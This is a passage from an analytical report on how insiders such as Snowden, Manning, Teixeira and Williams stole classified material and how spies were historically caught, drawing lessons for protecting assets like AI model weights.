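According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden began mass downloads on 12 July 2012. He started with internal web pages at the NSA and other agencies, which he collected with ordinary tools that administrators already had. He then used his administrator rights to search colleagues' personal network drives and copy what interested him. The committee also says he persuaded several co-workers to share their credentials, which let him reach material his own account could not. One of those co-workers lost their clearance as a result.

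The NSA's systems raised no alarm about the volume of data Snowden moved, because moving large amounts of data was part of his work. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's drive was using far more storage than most people's and asked him about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job, and it seems nobody pursued it further.

In March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst, which gave him access to more documents. The new office lacked the computer set-up he had been using to remove files, so he drove back to his old building after hours, although his new job gave him no reason to go there.

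Snowden told his supervisor in May that he needed medical leave, and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June, after his leave ran out, and reported him to the NSA on 5 June. The Guardian published the first article based on his documents the same day, nearly 11 months after the mass downloads began. He revealed his name four days later and reached Moscow on 23 June.

### How many documents did he take?

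According to the committee, Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and a Top Secret network that the intelligence agencies share. That figure excludes another 374,000 files that were blank. A defence official testified that the documents would be more than three miles high if printed and stacked.

Officials had earlier estimated that Snowden took about 1.77 million documents. In 2014 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that "some things we thought he got, he apparently didn't", according to Newsweek's *How Much Did Snowden Take*. The estimate at that point, reported in Kelley's *The US Now Thinks Snowden Took 1.5 Million Documents*, was that he had given 200,000 documents to journalists and had "probably downloaded" up to 1.5 million more.

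Critics say the large numbers include documents that were accessed, not only those that were stolen. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Lie About Edward Snowden That Just Won't Die* traces the claim of 1.7 million stolen documents to an NSA official's remark that Snowden had "accessed" or "touched" that many at some point in his career. Snowden has served on the foundation's board. He says he took far fewer, and told WIRED that he had left "digital bread crumbs" so that investigators could distinguish what he copied from what he only viewed, according to Softpedia's *Snowden Says NSA Still Hasn't Figured Out What Files He Took*.

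Estimates of what the journalists received are lower but also inconsistent. Two of the reporters, Glenn Greenwald and Ewen MacAskill, put the number at around 60,000 documents, according to Techdirt's *Pentagon Report That Supposedly Shows How Much Harm Snowden Caused*. The British government told a court that Greenwald's partner was carrying 58,000 documents related to British intelligence when police stopped him at Heathrow airport. If both numbers are right, nearly everything Snowden handed over concerned British intelligence, which seems unlikely given what the newspapers published. By August 2016, news outlets had published or cited fewer than about 1,500 files, less than a tenth of one percent of the 1.5 million.

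The 1.5 million figure is best read as the official estimate of how many documents Snowden removed, not how many anyone else received. The NSA's inability to determine what he took is also a security failure, because an agency that doesn't know what it lost has to assume the worst. The Pentagon therefore reviewed all 1.5 million documents.

### His reasons, and whether he complained first

Snowden says he acted because the NSA was spying on ordinary people without their knowledge. He has called Clapper's testimony to Congress in March 2013 his "breaking point". But the committee says he began the mass downloads eight months before that testimony, a few weeks after a manager reprimanded him for copying a senior executive on an email argument about a software update.

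The dates show that Clapper's testimony did not start the downloading, but they are weaker evidence that the email argument did. The committee's own report quotes a co-worker from an earlier posting who remembered Snowden saying, well before the argument in Hawaii, that the government had overreached on surveillance. Snowden may have acted out of both resentment and principle.

Snowden also says he raised his concerns with more than ten officials. The committee found no evidence of this. It did find an April 2013 email to the NSA's lawyers asking whether a training course had wrongly ranked executive orders equal to laws, but he sent it after he had removed documents. VICE News' *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns* reports that some co-workers told NSA investigators they had discussed the Constitution and internet privacy with him. The agency decided that these conversations did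 not count as raising concerns, because nobody remembered him mentioning a specific NSA programme. The two accounts are compatible if Snowden counts conversations with colleagues and the NSA counts only complaints about particular programmes.

The committee says that Snowden could have gone to an inspector general or to Congress, and that a Defense Department regulation would have protected him from retaliation. But it concedes that the 1998 whistleblower law for intelligence staff, which covered contractors, did not explicitly prohibit reprisals.

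### Public benefit and official damage

Manning's defenders point to her documents, which showed far more civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan than the government had reported, according to The Intercept's *Chelsea Manning Appeals Unprecedented Conviction* (2016). Her lawyers argued that she believed the public had a right to know the toll of the wars. The ACLU (2016), a civil liberties group, told the U.S. Army Court of Criminal Appeals that the Espionage Act was unconstitutional where it stopped judges from considering the public's interest in a disclosure. The court rejected that kind of argument and held that she had no First Amendment right to make the disclosures, according to the Knight Institute's summary of *United States v. Manning* (2018).

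Officials testified at Manning's trial about serious damage. A 2011 government review, which BuzzFeed News' *Secret Government Report* made public, was more measured. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the reviewers examined more than 740,000 pages and concluded with "high confidence" that the Iraq records would have no direct personal impact on American leaders in Iraq. They were more worried about Afghanistan, where the records could seriously harm people who had helped the Americans.

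The case for Snowden rests largely on the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records, which few people outside government knew about before he disclosed it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended the agency's bulk storage of the records. Neither seems likely to have happened so soon without the leak.

The House Intelligence Committee says the vast majority of the documents Snowden removed had nothing to do with privacy. They concerned military and intelligence work, and the committee says their loss cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars and would eventually cost billions. According to the committee's summary, a Pentagon review identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of them related to military capabilities. The summary also says Snowden has been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he arrived in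 Moscow. He denies having shared the full set of documents with anyone. The gravest claims are that American troops would be at greater risk if Russia or China had the files, but the public version of the report does not establish that they do.

Much of this disagreement comes from people judging different documents. Exposing the phone-records programme required very few of the documents Snowden took, so a person can consistently think he was right to expose it and wrong to take a vast quantity of unrelated military material.

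### Size and effort

Before computers, stealing twice as many documents took roughly twice the work. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, spent many nights in 1969 photocopying about 7,000 pages. Opening and saving Manning's 250,000 cables by hand, at one a minute, would have taken more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Manning instead used a program that downloaded them while she did other things.

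How Manning downloaded the cables also mattered in law. One of her convictions was for exceeding her authorised access to a computer, and she argued that she was authorised to open the cables. The appeals court upheld the conviction because she had used an unauthorised program to download them. The judges wrote that the case would have presented "a different issue" if she had clicked through to each of the more than 75 cables in question and downloaded them one at a time.

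Because copying is so easy, insiders can also take files they have not read. Fuchs chose what to pass on and could explain it, but the House Intelligence Committee thinks even Snowden probably does not know everything he took. Manning assured WikiLeaks that the war reports contained nothing that would identify sources, but she could hardly have checked hundreds of thousands of them. The 2011 review still raised concerns about the safety of Afghan sources.

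Finding a recipient had also become easier. Wilder considers this the greatest effect of the new technology, since a would-be spy or leaker can now find a customer or publisher online. WikiLeaks posted descriptions of the information it wanted, and Manning searched government databases for it.

These thefts were so easy partly because text takes up very little space. The weights of a large AI model take up much more, which may make them somewhat harder to steal.

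The committee thought a few fairly simple measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced the number of documents he took. The NSA could have automatically detected bulk-downloading tools, disabled removable media on the computers of staff who didn't need it, and required two people for any transfer to such media. After he left, the NSA included several such controls in its list of planned fixes, but more than a year later it still hadn't finished some of the simpler ones.

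## Why did the 2023 Discord leaks happen after a decade of reform?

President Obama issued Executive Order 13587 in response to Manning's leak more than 11 years before classified documents about the war in Ukraine spread across the internet in April 2023. The documents came from Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, who had been sharing intelligence with friends on Discord for over a year. His supervisors had seen him reading secrets he had no reason to read and had told him to stop, but nobody took away his access.

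### A technician on a Top Secret network

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and served with the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis, a base on Cape Cod. His title was Cyber Defense Operations Journeyman, but he mostly maintained and repaired the classified workstations that other people used, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. In 2021 he received a Top Secret clearance covering compartmented information, which his job required. It gave him access to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the Top Secret network from which Snowden had taken some of his documents.

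Teixeira was a privileged user, who needed access to the system but did not need to read the intelligence on it. The Air Force Inspector General investigated his wing after the leak and found that its members had confused access to a classified system with a need to know what was on it. Defense One (2023) reported that many "disregarded" the requirement to have a valid reason for looking. The limits on what Teixeira could take had therefore failed before he posted anything.

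### What the vetting turned up

In March 2018, when Teixeira was 16, his high school suspended him after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails, guns at the school and racial threats. He said he had been talking about a video game. The local police at first refused him a firearms permit because of these remarks. Prosecutors told the court that he applied again in 2020 and cited his position of trust in the government as a reason to let him own a gun.

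Teixeira's background investigation raised possible concerns, but officials still granted the clearance. The Inspector General found that nobody passed the investigation's results to Teixeira's unit. He thought the unit might have acted faster on later warning signs if it had known the results. The NSA also had not known what the CIA had recorded about Snowden.

It is less clear that the vetting itself failed. Many teenagers who say alarming things grow into reliable adults, and threats of violence are weak evidence that someone will leak documents. A stricter adjudicator could have denied Teixeira a clearance, but probably for fear of violence, and the same standard would have excluded other people who went on to keep secrets.

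### From typed notes to photographs

The Justice Department says Teixeira began sharing classified information on Discord in or around January 2022. The Inspector General dates the start to February, the month Russia invaded Ukraine. Attorney General Merrick Garland said Teixeira was trying "to impress anonymous friends on the internet". Teixeira had no handler or buyer.

At first Teixeira typed out what he had read. Later he posted images of hundreds of documents, nearly all with their classification markings visible. To find material, he ran hundreds of searches unrelated to his duties, some of which prosecutors recovered from the network's records. In July 2022, for example, he used a classified system to look up several mass shootings, including those in Las Vegas, Buffalo and Uvalde. These were unusual searches for a computer technician at an intelligence unit. The system logged them,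 but no one seems to have looked at the log until after the leak, so by that summer both detection and the limits on access had failed.

The staffing of the night shift also helped Teixeira. The Inspector General found that a crew of about three people looked after the facility at night and that they sometimes worked alone for hours. Nobody monitored what they printed. At the plea hearing, a prosecutor said Teixeira had "accessed and printed hundreds of classified documents", as Good Morning America reported. After Snowden, the House Intelligence Committee had recommended requiring two people for transfers to removable media. But people can take out documents on paper as well as on a USB stick if nobody checks what they print or carry out of the building.

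### What his supervisors saw

Air Force memos that prosecutors filed in court record three occasions on which supervisors noticed what Teixeira was doing.

On 15 September 2022, a staff sergeant saw Teixeira take notes on classified intelligence and put a note in his pocket. Supervisors told him to stop taking such notes, but the Inspector General found that nobody checked what was on the note or whether he had shredded it.

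On 25 October, he attended an intelligence briefing and asked very specific questions. A master sergeant suspected he was ignoring the earlier instruction. His superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence and suggested he look into retraining for an intelligence job.

On 30 January 2023, another master sergeant saw Teixeira on the Top Secret network reading intelligence that had nothing to do with his work, and recorded this in a memo a few days later.

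On all three dates, a person in authority detected Teixeira's misconduct and understood that it was wrong. The failure was in the unit's response. It should have told security officials and suspended his access while they investigated, but it left him at the same workstation with the same account.

Some of this had an innocent explanation. The wing's leaders had encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. The Inspector General criticised the practice because it gave technicians more classified information than they needed and made it awkward to question anyone's need to know. A supervisor who saw Teixeira reading intelligence might have thought he was a keen young airman taking a permitted interest too far.

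The Inspector General concluded that three members of Teixeira's unit knew they had a duty to report his behaviour and intentionally did not, and that some feared security officials would "overreact". The Inspector General thought the leak might have ended several months sooner if any of the three had come forward.

That estimate seems reasonable. A report in September 2022 would have come after at least seven months of disclosures, too late to prevent the leak, but it could have prevented most of the worst part. According to an FBI affidavit, a member of the Discord group said Teixeira began photographing documents at home in about January 2023 because he was worried about being caught copying out text at work. If so, the warnings had led him to change his method but not to stop. The photographs were also more damaging than his typed summaries, because the visible markings gave people good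 reason to believe the documents were real.

### How the FBI found him

The documents stayed within Teixeira's small group until 28 February 2023, when a teenage member began reposting some of them on another Discord server. They then spread to larger servers and, in early April, to Telegram and Twitter. GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024) notes that they eventually reached pro-Russian military bloggers. When American newspapers reported the leak on 6 April, secret documents had been circulating outside the original group for more than five weeks, with no public sign that the government had noticed.

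Teixeira used his government computer to search for the word "leak" on the day the story broke. He also destroyed his devices, deleted his accounts and urged his online friends to do the same.

The FBI interviewed a member of the group on 10 April and obtained billing records from Discord that contained Teixeira's name and address. An agency that logged access to certain documents found that he had viewed one in February, about a day before its contents appeared on Discord. Agents arrested him at his family's home on 13 April, a week after the first newspaper reports.

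The logs were very useful once investigators had a document and a suspect. With neither, someone would have had to notice Teixeira's searches among everyone else's on the network.

### Punishment

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to colonels. WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) reported that the penalties ranged from removal from command to non-judicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a trial. Colonel Sean Riley, who led the wing, lost his command. When the Air Force learned of the leak, it took the wing's intelligence group off its mission, and other organisations were still doing the work in December 2023, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

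Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts under the Espionage Act. Under the plea deal, prosecutors agreed not to bring further charges under the Act, and he had to give officials a full account of what he had done. Prosecutors asked for 200 months in prison, and on 12 November 2024 Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 180 months (15 years). "I don't find any ambiguity here as to what you were doing being wrong," she told him, as CBS News reported. A military court later convicted him of obstructing justice and gave him a dishonourable discharge.

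### The Pentagon's review

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a 45-day review after the arrest. According to Federal News Network, the Pentagon published a fact sheet and Austin's memo of 30 June 2023, but not the review itself. Outsiders can therefore read the conclusions but not most of the evidence for them.

The reviewers found no "single point of failure", ABC7 reported. Officials also said that the department had no systemic problem protecting classified information and that the overwhelming majority of its staff followed the rules. However, Bertuca (2023) reported in *DOD working new information security policies following leak* that they had found steady growth in the numbers of secure facilities and of people with access to sensitive information.

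High compliance is less reassuring when one technician can print hundreds of documents. The Inspector General's findings also cast doubt on the claim that nothing was systemically wrong. He found confusion about need-to-know across a unit, at several ranks, and the same confusion could easily arise elsewhere.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Austin ordered military departments to put all their secure facilities in a central tracking system, ban personal electronic devices inside them, and appoint control officers for Top Secret material. He also called for a joint office to oversee insider-threat work and the monitoring of users on all the Defense Department's networks. CNN (2023) quoted a senior official as saying that such monitoring would, for example, alert security staff if "someone was doing something unusual on the system".

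A device ban would not have stopped Teixeira from carrying paper home and photographing it. Stricter control of Top Secret documents might have, if it covered copies that people printed themselves. Monitoring addresses his searches most directly. It would help most if alerts went to security officials outside the unit, since people inside it had already noticed his behaviour and did not report it.

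Much of the official response to the leaks was a demand to follow existing rules. In an April 2023 memo, the U.S. Department of Defense (2023) reminded staff that they had to report possible compromises of classified information immediately. It also told its organisations to check that they were following existing policies on access and monitoring, and to give people only the access they needed.

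### Rahman and Laatsch

Cases since 2024 give mixed evidence on whether practice improved. A tip ended one alleged theft within about three months of its first known step, while two others went on much longer before anyone identified the insider. These are only the cases that came to light, so they can't show how many thefts monitoring has prevented or missed.

Asif Rahman had worked for the CIA since 2016 and held a Top Secret clearance. On 17 October 2024, he printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's preparations to strike Iran, took them home and passed on copies, which were on social media by the next day. The FBI arrested him in Cambodia on 12 November.

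The investigation was quick, but Rahman had started leaking much earlier. He admitted taking about five classified documents in the spring of 2024 and roughly ten more that autumn, and sharing their contents with people who had no right to them. His leaking lasted about six months or more, and the government appears to have begun looking for him only after the Israeli documents became public. A limit on bulk copying would have done little to stop someone who took so few documents. He pleaded guilty in January 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison that June.

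In Nathan Laatsch's case, the authorities intervened early. He was a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, in the division responsible for finding insiders who might leak secrets. In March 2025, according to prosecutors, he emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it classified information because he disagreed with the Trump administration. The FBI learned of the offer, and an undercover agent replied in the foreign government's name.

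Prosecutors say Laatsch then copied classified information by hand at his desk over several days, hid the notes in his clothing and took them out of the building. On 1 May he left a memory stick in a park in northern Virginia, where the FBI collected it. Agents arrested him on 29 May as he tried to hand over more. The FBI controlled both exchanges, so the foreign government did not receive the material he left for it.

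Laatsch used pen and paper, which left no print record or suspicious file transfer, and he had more reason than most to know what his agency's software could detect. Investigators could watch him at his desk because they already knew whom to watch. If he had approached a hostile government that welcomed his offer, the FBI might never have received the tip.

### Williams and the stolen exploits

Peter Williams took working software, so his case is more relevant to AI weights than cases in which insiders took documents. Williams, an Australian who had earlier worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds flaws in widely used software and builds exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to break into computers and phones. It sells the exploits only to the US government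 and a few close allies.

Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises itself as a supplier to the Russian government. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, under contracts that provided for an initial payment and further payments if he supported the software after the sale. He received about $1.3 million. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million and said the tools could have given their users access to millions of devices.

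Prosecutors charged Williams with stealing trade secrets rather than with espionage, so he is a cleared insider only in a loose sense. But he posed the same problem, because he was vetted and trusted, and his job gave him access to something a foreign state would pay for.

Trenchant kept its exploits on a secure network that was separated from the internet and required multi-factor authentication. Williams got around these defences easily because he was authorised to use the network. As a senior manager, he had what prosecutors called "super-user" access, which let him see the network's activity, logs and software. He copied the components to a portable drive, took them out of the company's offices and sent them to the broker over encrypted channels under a false name.

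Williams's seniority also protected him after Trenchant discovered the leak. In October 2024, the company learned that an outside broker had one of its products. Williams oversaw the internal investigation, which found no sign of a break-in. He kept selling exploits while the FBI investigated, and prosecutors said he stood by while the company blamed another employee for his actions. He met FBI agents several times and, when they asked how someone might steal the software, described a method much like his own. He confessed in August 2025, after agents confronted him with evidence, and pleaded guilty that October. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

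The theft went on for about two and a half years before the company learned of any leak, and for most of another year before investigators stopped it. It involved eight components, far fewer than Snowden's 1.5 million documents. A system that looks for unusual volumes of data could easily miss a theft that small, particularly by a manager with a legitimate reason to handle the files.

A stolen exploit, like a stolen set of model weights, works for anyone who has a copy, and a buyer does not need to know how the flaw was found. But an exploit loses its value once the software's maker learns of the flaw and fixes it, so a company that quickly discovers the theft of its exploit can limit the harm. An AI developer has no comparable way to disable a stolen copy of its model.

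Requiring a second authorised person for every copy to a portable drive would have been the most direct obstacle to Williams. It would have worked only if that person was willing to question Williams, who was the general manager, and if someone else controlled the logs.

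## How were convicted spies and leakers actually caught?

The FBI arrested Teixeira a week after newspapers first reported his leak, but Williams sold exploits for about three years before investigators stopped him. Much of the difference comes from how the authorities learned that something was wrong. Figures on American spies since the 1940s suggest that the authorities have most often found established spies through information from the foreign service the spies worked for.

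### Three sets of figures

Herbig's 2017 study of 209 Americans uses the largest of the public datasets. Coders used newspapers, biographies and published case histories to record how each person began, how long they spied and what happened to them. The study includes convicted spies, and also people who defected, died or received immunity if there was clear evidence against them. Herbig sorts them by the year they began to spy, not the year of their arrest. Published sources are often vague about the work of finding and stopping spies, and none of her tables shows how many people investigators found by each method.

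Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, compiled a similar dataset of 139 Americans charged with spying during the Cold War or soon after it. They also relied on public information, and they made some mistakes. For example, they write in the main text that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, started spying in 1991, but in the appendix they give the date as about 1984.

The third set comes from *Treason 101*, a government security-education sheet on how spies are caught. The sheet is undated but mentions a 1996 arrest, so it dates from 1996 or later. It doesn't list its cases or describe a method. It was meant to discourage people from spying, which was a reason to stress how often spies fail.

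| Source | People counted | Stopped at the start | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig | 209 Americans, grouped by when they began | Intercepted before passing anything: 9% (1947–1979), 39% (1980–1989), 28% (1990–2015) | Spied for five years or more: 37%, 26%, 18% |
| Taylor and Snow | 139 Americans, leaving out defectors who got away | Caught at the first attempt: 23% (1945–1977), 38% (1978 onwards) | None comparable |
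| *Treason 101* | Cleared Americans arrested for espionage | Arrested before doing any damage: 26% (over 20 years) | Caught in the first year: 47%. Exposed by a source or defector in the foreign service: about half |

These percentages differ partly because they measure different events. A person caught at the first attempt may already have handed over a document, so Taylor and Snow could count someone whom Herbig would not. The sheet's figure depends on what someone judged to be damage.

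Herbig also includes people without clearances and people who escaped abroad, while the sheet covers only cleared people who were arrested. The studies also appear to group spies by different dates. John Walker, a Navy radioman, began spying in 1967, and the FBI arrested him in 1985. He is in Herbig's earliest cohort, but Taylor and Snow appear to sort spies by date of capture, which would put him in their later group.

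The figures are closer than they look, though. People who spied for less than a year or never passed anything make up 52 percent of Herbig's 1980s cohort and 49 percent of her latest one. The sheet's 47 percent is close to both, assuming it includes the 26 percent arrested before they did any damage.

### Why so many spies failed in the 1980s

In both Herbig's dataset and the 1997 one, the share of spies who failed at the start rose after the late 1970s. Taylor and Snow attribute much of this rise to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a special court to approve wiretaps on foreign agents in secret. Before then, courts had often rejected evidence from wiretaps that only the president or attorney general had authorised. The attorney general approved an average of 177 such wiretaps a year between 1965 and 1974, and the new court approved 530 a year between 1980 and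 1994.

The people who tried to spy had also changed. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier edition of Herbig's study, compared 39 people intercepted before they passed anything with 111 who succeeded. Three-quarters of the interceptions took place in the 1980s. The people intercepted were all white men, with a median age of 24, and 36 of the 39 had volunteered to spy. Most were junior servicemen, and many had acted on impulse. One sailor tried to sell stolen code cards to the US Secret Service, a law enforcement agency. The people who succeeded had a median age of 34 and were much more likely to hold a Top Secret clearance.

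A surge of careless volunteers probably explains much of the 1980s peak in the interception rate. The rate fell from 39 percent in Herbig's 1980s cohort to 28 percent in the next one, even though the surveillance law remained in force and Congress extended it to physical searches after Ames's arrest in 1994. If the law had been the main reason for the high rate, the rate should have stayed high. The law may still have made prosecutions easier.

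### Sources at the receiving end

According to *Treason 101*, information from members of foreign intelligence services who defected or were already working for the United States exposed about half of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage. A spy can't prevent this through his own conduct, because he can't control what happens to his secrets after he hands them over.

Sources may account for a higher share of cases among spies who did real damage. When the FBI catches a would-be spy at his first approach, he has usually not yet dealt with the foreign intelligence service, so a source there has nothing to report. If such cases made up about a quarter of the total, as the sheet's figures suggest, sources would account for roughly two-thirds of the rest. This estimate is rough because the sheet's percentages may cover different periods.

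Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, knew how the bureau looked for spies. That knowledge helped him avoid detection for two decades, but it could not protect him from somebody who could remove his file in Moscow. He first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in 1979. In 1985, as Herbig and Wiskoff recount, he mailed an offer to the home of a Soviet embassy official and began a second period of spying, this time for the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service. In 2000 American investigators obtained part of the KGB's file on him from a former Russian officer, and the FBI arrested him in February 2001.

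A government may find it hard to use a source's information without exposing the source. Clyde Conrad, an American sergeant in West Germany, sold NATO war plans to Hungary from 1975. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) reports that the Justice Department wanted full openness in court, while the CIA wanted to protect its sources behind the Iron Curtain. The agencies could not agree, so the United States handed the case to West Germany, which arrested Conrad in August 1988.

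A foreign intelligence service can also mislead the investigators hunting for its spy. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) describes a KGB disinformation campaign to protect Ames, which included sending a KGB officer to pose as someone willing to work for the Americans. Investigators who rely on such sources therefore need a way to tell real ones from false ones.

Governments can also learn what a foreign service knows by reading its messages. The decrypted Venona cables exposed Fuchs and contained the most damaging evidence against Julius Rosenberg. Taylor and Snow explain that prosecutors convicted Rosenberg without the cables because using them in court would have revealed the method. The National Security Agency did not release them until 1995.

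Investigators sometimes find evidence of a leak by accident, in the recipient's possession. In late 2000 a sailor, Hassan Abujihaad, began writing to a London-based website that supported violent jihad. Police who raided the home of the site's founder found a disk with the planned route of a group of American warships, including Abujihaad's own. The FBI was not looking for a leak from the Navy. According to Herbig, the disk led investigators to Abujihaad, along with information from a former roommate arrested in another terrorism case. Agents arrested him in March 2007, six years after the ships had sailed.

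### Spouses and colleagues

John Walker sold Navy secrets to the Soviet Union for more than 17 years and recruited his brother and son. His former wife eventually reported him to the FBI, but the Navy was lucky that she did, and she could have done so years earlier. A spy's family often knows something, because spying brings in money and causes absences that have to be explained at home. But relatives may stay silent because they benefit from the money or fear going to prison themselves, and Aldrich Ames's wife was imprisoned as well as her husband.

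Colleagues see more of a spy's work, though less of his private life. Herbig and Wiskoff found that co-workers' reports led to some arrests, but that other spies continued because their co-workers were reluctant to report them. Conrad told at least four Army colleagues about an illegal way to make money, and none reported it. Camp quotes one who later told investigators that he "just figured that Old Clyde had something going". Many soldiers in the unit traded on the black market, so Conrad's hints did not sound like espionage.

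Ana Montes was an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) who had spied for Cuba since 1985. In 1996 Reg Brown, a DIA counterintelligence analyst, reported concerns about her behaviour after attending a security briefing. Investigators interviewed Montes but didn't have enough evidence to open a formal case.

In 2000 Scott Carmichael, the investigator who had taken Brown's report, heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. He later wrote that he matched Montes to the FBI's description within 15 minutes. Identifying her took both the FBI's information and Brown's report, which had not been enough by itself to justify a case.

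Even then, investigators needed more than a year to gather evidence without alerting Montes. She was about to move to a CIA headquarters post with access to more secrets. The DIA's director stopped the move by suspending all such assignments, so that she would not suspect she was the reason. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, shortly before she was due to see American war plans.

Brown's part in the case is encouraging, but it depended on things employers can't take for granted. He noticed the behaviour, was willing to report a colleague, and had somewhere to send the report, which his agency kept on file for four years.

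### Money

Ames is the usual example of a spy whose spending gave him away. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning about $62,000 a year. The KGB had paid him almost $1.9 million by May 1989, according to its statement of account, which Taylor and Snow reproduce.

But the Ames investigation was slow. The FBI was looking for a spy in the CIA by 1987, dropped the search in 1989 and resumed it in 1991. It identified Ames in March 1993 and arrested him 11 months later. At least ten people died because of his reports. The cash purchase should have been easy to check against his salary, but unexplained wealth is a useful clue only if somebody compares it with the person's income and follows up. Conrad's colleagues had also seen his expensive furniture and collection of gold coins.

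Few spies are paid enough for their spending to expose them. In the 2002 dataset, Herbig and Wiskoff found that 45 percent of offenders apparently received nothing, often because the authorities stopped them before they were paid. Only four may have received $1 million or more. Among those whose pay is known, the most common range was $10,000 to $100,000, which a careful person could spend over several years without attracting much attention.

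### Watched embassies

Volunteer spies run a high risk of being caught when they first contact a foreign government. Counterintelligence officers know many of the foreign intelligence officers in their country and watch the embassies where they work. According to Taylor and Snow, at least 16 people in their dataset had telephoned or walked into the Soviet Embassy since 1976 to offer secrets. The FBI intercepted each approach, met the person and made an arrest.

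In 1984, Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop, offered to sell information on radar for $25,000 to an FBI agent posing as a KGB officer. Another man threw a package of classified papers over the Soviet Embassy's wall with a note asking for payment. The Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department, which collected the papers.

Some people who contacted foreign embassies still passed information, although the record of interceptions at one embassy looks perfect. In the 2002 dataset, 50 people began by contacting a foreign embassy, but the authorities intercepted only 39 people by any method, so at least 11 of the 50 must have passed information. William Kampiles, a junior CIA employee, avoided surveillance in Washington by taking a stolen satellite manual to Greece, where he sold it to the Soviet Embassy for $3,000. Hanssen avoided the embassy altogether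 by sending a letter to an official's home. By Herbig's count, at least six people who began in 1990 or later made their first contact over the internet.

Recruits are harder to stop because the foreign service makes the first approach. Of the 54 recruits in the 2002 dataset, 51 passed information. A foreign service also tends to choose people with good access and assess them before making an offer, so its recruits are likely to be more useful than the average volunteer. For an organisation worried about a capable state, the figures for recruits are probably a better guide than those for young male volunteers who telephoned an embassy.

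### A leaker's own publicity

In 1984, Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst who also worked part-time for the British defence publisher *Jane's*, gave it three secret satellite photographs. *Jane's* published them, and the authorities caught Morison the same year. Publicity also led investigators to Teixeira. Manning confided in a stranger, and Snowden publicly identified himself.

Public leaks can make detection look faster than it is, because Teixeira and Rahman had both been disclosing secrets for months before the leaks that led to their arrests became public.

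### From first offence to arrest

The cases below illustrate the different ways spies and leakers were caught. They include several of the most damaging spies, so an average across these cases would not be a fair estimate for all offenders.

| Person | First known offence | Arrest | Years | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen | 1979 | 2001 | 21, with breaks | A KGB file from a Russian source |
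| John Walker | 1967 | 1985 | 17 | His former wife |
| Ana Montes | 1985 | 2001 | 16 | A colleague's report and an FBI search |
| Clyde Conrad | 1975 | 1988 | 13 | An investigation that drew on CIA sources |
| Julius Rosenberg | 1940 | 1950 | 10 | A chain of confessions that began with decrypted cables |
| Aldrich Ames | 1984 or 1985 | 1994 | 9 to 10 | A long search, helped by his spending |
| Klaus Fuchs | 1941 | 1950 | 8 | Decrypted cables |
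| Hassan Abujihaad | 2000 or 2001 | 2007 | 6 | A disk found at the recipient's home |
| Jack Teixeira | 2022 | 2023 | About 1 | Publication and Discord's records |
| Chelsea Manning | 2010 | 2010 | Under 1 | Her own messages to a stranger |
| Samuel Morison | 1984 | 1984 | Under 1 | Publication |
| Thomas Cavanagh | 1984 | 1984 | Under 1 | An undercover FBI agent |

The people caught within about a year had either made their disclosures visible or dealt with the FBI from the beginning. Those who quietly passed secrets to a government or an armed movement went at least six years before they were caught.

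In a more recent Swedish case, two men gave Russian military intelligence secret material for nearly ten years, according to the Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Comment from the prosecutors on verdict concerning gross espionage*. One of them obtained it through his jobs at the Swedish Security Service and the armed forces. The Security Service began investigating in 2017, but the authorities did not detain the men until 2021.

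### The spies nobody found

All these figures leave out undiscovered spies, so they make defences look better than they are. In Herbig's latest cohort, the authorities intercepted 19 of 67 known offenders, or 28 percent. Nobody knows how many other people spied in that period without being discovered, but if there were 33 more, for example, the true rate would be 19 percent.

Some known cases are also missing. Herbig and Wiskoff note that the government has kept some secret and chosen not to prosecute others, often to avoid discussing classified information in court. Including these cases could raise the interception rate if agencies quietly dismissed people they had stopped in time, or lower it if they hid serious losses.

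The fall in long spying careers, from 37 to 26 to 18 percent, is also less reassuring than it looks because Herbig's data end in 2015. Spies who began before 1980 had at least 35 years to be discovered, while someone who began in 2012 could not yet have spied for five years. Anyone who began in 2000 and was still undetected in 2015 would not appear in the study. Some of the fall, which Herbig calls heartening, may be real, but later discoveries would probably raise the 18 percent.

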